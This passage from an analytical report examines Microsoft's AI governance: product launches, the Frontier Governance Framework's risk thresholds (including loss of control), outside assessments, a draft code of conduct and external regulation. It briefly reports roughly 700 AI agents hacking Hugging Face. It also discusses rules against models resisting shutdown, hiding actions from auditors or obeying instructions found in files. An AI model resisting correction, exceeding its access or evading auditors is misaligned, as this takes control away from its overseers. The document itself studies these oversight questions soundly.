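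Microsoft said it had robust internal channels for such concerns and appreciated employees' efforts to test its technology. After CNBC's report, it blocked several prompts Jones had identified, including "pro choice", but CNBC found that others, such as "car accident", still produced gory pictures. Microsoft could probably have blocked the same prompts in December. It seems to have responded faster to press coverage than to a report from its own engineer, which weakens its argument that it fixes problems quickly once it learns of them. The filters did improve, although Jones had wanted the product off the market until it had better safeguards.

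### Who made the decisions

Microsoft's leaders above the Office set the pace of releases. Montgomery attributed the pressure to Nadella and Scott, and he announced the decisions to shrink the Ethics and Society team and later to close it. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the Office sought either decision, so it would be unfair to count the layoffs as a failure of the Office.

Scott also leads the Responsible AI Council with Brad Smith. If the Office had wanted to delay Bing, it might therefore have had to make its case to one of the executives pressing for speed. Smith could have taken the Office's side, but the Office had no route of appeal inside the Council that was independent of those executives.

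The Office bears some responsibility for gaps in its rules. Its Impact Assessment was built around intended uses, so it was a poor fit for an open-ended chatbot. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI only in 2023, although it had been working with OpenAI since 2019 and testing chatbots on the public since 2020, so the Office had time to anticipate the problem. Better rules might not have caught Sydney's problems, but they could have required a team to test long conversations or to start with short ones.

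It is harder to say who was at fault for the reviews themselves. In its account of the Bing launch, Microsoft credits red teamers and a "multidisciplinary team of experts", and mentions no decision by the Office. The Office may have approved the launch, or others may have overruled its objections. In the India test, somebody at Microsoft let GPT-4 reach the public before the required review, but the published accounts do not identify that person or establish whether the Office knew. The two cases call for different remedies. Better tests would help a review foresee problems, but preventing a product team from bypassing the review requires someone with the power to block the release.

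Microsoft did not always put speed first in later years, though the evidence is thin. In early 2025 Nadella pushed to get R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, onto Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and engineers tested and released it in record time. That August, however, Microsoft offered Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to customers only in a limited preview because of safety concerns, according to *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025). Holding back Grok hurt Microsoft less than delaying Bing would have, since Grok was another company's product and Azure already offered many alternatives.

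## How far the rules bind frontier models, and who checks

Microsoft has a separate policy for frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The policy grew out of voluntary safety commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. Microsoft published the first version in February 2025 and a revision a year later. The revised version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how Microsoft tests these models and who approves their release, details that the company's annual reports leave out.

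### From benchmark to release decision

Microsoft tracks five capabilities. The original three were help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with destructive cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone. In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

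Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks for general skills that tend to precede these capabilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. It runs the screening several times during training, before deployment, and at least every six months after that. It gives no score at which a model moves on to the next step and says only that "any model demonstrating frontier capabilities" moves on.

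In the next step, the deeper capability assessment, testers try to draw out everything the model can do. They may fine-tune it (train it further for the task), connect it to tools or run several copies together. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside evaluators. Those evaluators sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes only review Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability, before counting any safeguards:

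| Level | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only public information | Helps gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple phishing or spoofing for a low-skilled person | Completes software tasks of a few hours but needs human help with complex errors |
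| High | Gives an expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or a person with a general science education meaningful help with a known one | Gives a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Completes a range of tasks worth several days of human labour and corrects its own errors, or does most coding at expert level |
| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one far easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts defeat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |

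Microsoft tracks loss of control and manipulation but has no such thresholds for either, so no defined test result would trigger the steps that follow. It says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary AI rules. A high or critical rating requires further review and stronger safeguards. At the high level, for example, Microsoft encrypts the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and protects them against insiders and most criminal groups. It admits that security for the critical level needs more work. Safety measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and releasing it first to trusted users. Microsoft then rates the model again.

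The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff give them the test results and a recommendation, and must argue that the model is now at low or medium risk, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The officers or delegates must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

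Microsoft does not name the deciding officers. The framework's only stated role for the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who leads the Office, is to review changes to its practices before the company adopts them. She may also be one of the deciding officers or a delegate, but the Office has no veto of its own under the framework.

### Whether any level forbids release

Microsoft can release even a model first rated critical if safeguards lower its rating to medium. If they can't, Microsoft says it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods improve. This conditional ban is worded more firmly than many of the framework's other measures, which are qualified by "as appropriate."

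How much the ban restricts Microsoft depends on how the company judges the remaining risk. Assessors may consider protections in the surrounding product and in society, and how much the model adds to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Comparing a model with existing tools is sensible, since withholding help that is freely available elsewhere protects few people. But it also means a competitor's careless release could lower the rating of an equally dangerous Microsoft model.

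Autonomy is likely to be the hardest case. A model can learn to refuse questions about nerve agents without becoming less useful to most customers, but the ability to work alone for days is much of what people would pay for in an AI agent, so lowering it to medium would make the product worse. Microsoft's method allows the company to argue instead that approval steps and other controls around the model reduce the risk enough.

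### Models from other developers

Under the 2026 revision of the framework, Microsoft screens any model that falls under the frontier rules of an applicable law, such as the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act. It also screens models that it has "substantially" fine-tuned, including other developers' models. Fine-tuning is substantial if it used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10^25 operations, which makes the threshold about 3.3 × 10^24.

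Microsoft also offers many models it did not build, such as Grok and R1 on Azure, and uses OpenAI's models in its own products. The framework probably does not cover these models unless Microsoft substantially fine-tunes them. The laws the framework cites place their main duties on a model's developer, and Microsoft describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development". Microsoft's broader AI rules still apply to hosted models, and the joint Deployment Safety Board also reviews OpenAI's frontier models.

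Microsoft can choose to hold back a hosted model, as it did with Grok 4, but on this reading the 2026 framework would not have required it to.

WizardLM-2, which Microsoft withdrew in 2024, came before the framework. A similar model today would enter the frontier process only if it met one of the legal definitions or passed the fine-tuning threshold. Otherwise, only the ordinary rules would apply.

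### What outside assessors found

The most detailed outside assessment comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Microsoft scored 18%, equal to the median. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

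| Area | Microsoft | Median | Best practice across companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 24% | 20% | 75% |

The last column combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind those scores would score 51% overall, so 18% is low even compared with what the industry already does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field.

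These scores apply to the February 2025 version, the only one Microsoft had published when the study appeared, and some may now be out of date. The 2026 version describes open-ended searches for new dangers and detailed modelling of how each tracked risk could lead to harm, which could raise Microsoft's 7% score for identifying risks. It also provides for internal audit, an area in which seven of the twelve companies scored zero.

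Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because companies used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Microsoft's thresholds still have this problem because they depend on what counts as "meaningful" uplift, or help. The company argues that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science of testing is immature. That is a fair reason not to invent a precise number, but qualitative thresholds make it harder for an outsider to prove a breach.

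In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) looked at Microsoft's policies on AI agents more broadly. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, selected 142 passages and sorted them under 16 indicators, such as limits on use, human oversight and incident disclosure. They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much, reasoning that any gaps they found would be more telling.

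Microsoft did best on safety measures that matched its product strategy, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity, testing agents' capabilities and selling security tools. Its coverage was weaker on commitments that could cost it money, such as fixed red lines, emergency shutdown, remedies for people whom agents harm, and disclosure of incidents. Simons and colleagues also found that many critical risks fell into "sensitive" categories, which trigger internal notification and further governance steps but are not banned.

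This last finding is important, although "notification" understates a process that can impose conditions or rule out a use. Simons and colleagues also write that Microsoft does not prohibit the deployment of critical-risk models. They were working from the 2025 framework, and their claim is too strong for the 2026 text, which requires Microsoft to pause if it cannot reduce the risk. They are right that Microsoft has not named in advance any capability that would rule out deployment whatever the safeguards, not even the ability to fully automate AI research.

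They found no commitment to shut an agent down in an emergency. Their broader statement that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention also needs qualifying, because their own table of evidence includes software that detects and stops an agent's risky actions.

Both studies assess documents, so neither can show whether Microsoft follows its rules. SaferAI's team scored the presence of commitments, not their quality, and acknowledged that scoring involves judgment. Simons and colleagues caution that a measure missing from public documents may still exist, and they have yet to test whether independent coders would sort the passages the same way. They present the Microsoft case as an illustration of their method, not a verified assessment of the company.

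The best-known public ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies but not Microsoft. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Microsoft's pause clause contains no such condition, but OpenAI's pledge may matter most when a Microsoft product runs on an unmodified OpenAI model.

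### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own MAI models, published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* that describes how those models should behave. The Responsible AI Standard, by contrast, tells Microsoft's employees what they must do. The draft code runs to 37 pages, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

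Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). He said the need for safety had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July.

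Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a close reading of the draft code for businesses, explains that the code ranks first, followed by the deploying organisation's policies and then the user's preferences. An agent working alone needs an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it without new permission. It must not hide its actions from human auditors, and text it finds in files or on websites has no authority over it by default. If a model can complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the task.

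The draft has limited legal and practical force. It covers MAI models, including those that other organisations deploy, but not other developers' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. When the draft appeared, Microsoft was not using it in training, but planned a six-week consultation, a revised version towards the end of 2026, and use in model development from 2027. Microsoft calls the document a "north star" and does not guarantee that current models meet it.

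The published accounts of the draft code describe no formal link to the Standard. Hennis reports a general statement that the code does not replace internal or external safety, legal or governance processes. The Standard and the Frontier Governance Framework are both internal governance processes, so both presumably remain in force. The statement does not settle whether the Office must check a model against the code, or what happens if a model passes the Office's review but violates the code.

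The code could still help with one of the framework's gaps, Microsoft's lack of thresholds for loss of control. The draft lists behaviour that testers could measure, such as whether an agent stops when it should, and the Office could make these conditions for release. Until Microsoft does something like this, Hennis's advice to treat the code "as evidence, not as a control" is sound.

### Self-regulation and outside checks

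The main objection to all these documents is that Microsoft can rewrite, waive or reinterpret its rules when they become inconvenient. The record partly supports this objection, more strongly on some points than on others.

Microsoft's first revision of the framework added two dangers to the list, and the company published a log of its changes. Microsoft also promises to make material revisions public within 30 days. This is better than the practice Stelling and colleagues criticise, in which companies weakened commitments without clear justification. But the log is brief. In one entry, Microsoft writes that it aligned the framework's scope with regulation, but does not say whether the framework now covers more models or fewer.

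Waivers are a greater concern, because models reached the public before a required review in both the GPT-4 test in India and the WizardLM-2 release. The framework provides for internal audit, board oversight, and protected channels for employees to report problems, all inside the company. Reinterpretation would be harder still to detect, since the people who approve a release also decide whether its remaining risk is acceptable.

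In May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute to advance the science of AI evaluation. Simons and colleagues call the agreements the company's clearest move towards external scrutiny. Government testers may find dangers that Microsoft's staff miss, but Simons and colleagues don't report that either body can stop a release.

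The European rules have more force. Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Signing was voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. A regulator can then question Microsoft's choices, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine model providers that break the Act. Microsoft has these duties for the models it develops, but for an unmodified model that it hosts, they fall mainly on the original developer.

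California's law, SB 53, comes closest to addressing the objection about waivers. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. The law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Microsoft lists SB 53 among the laws that determine the scope of its own framework, but does not say there whether training any MAI model took that many operations. New York's RAISE Act, which Microsoft also lists, does not take effect until January 2027.

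Even where California's law applies, $1 million is a small sum for Microsoft. The law also leaves much of the drafting to the company. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording makes that harder to settle. If Microsoft promised to pause at a particular test result, the state could check whether it did. To enforce the current promise, the state would have to show that Microsoft identified a risk it could not "sufficiently mitigate" and released the model anyway.
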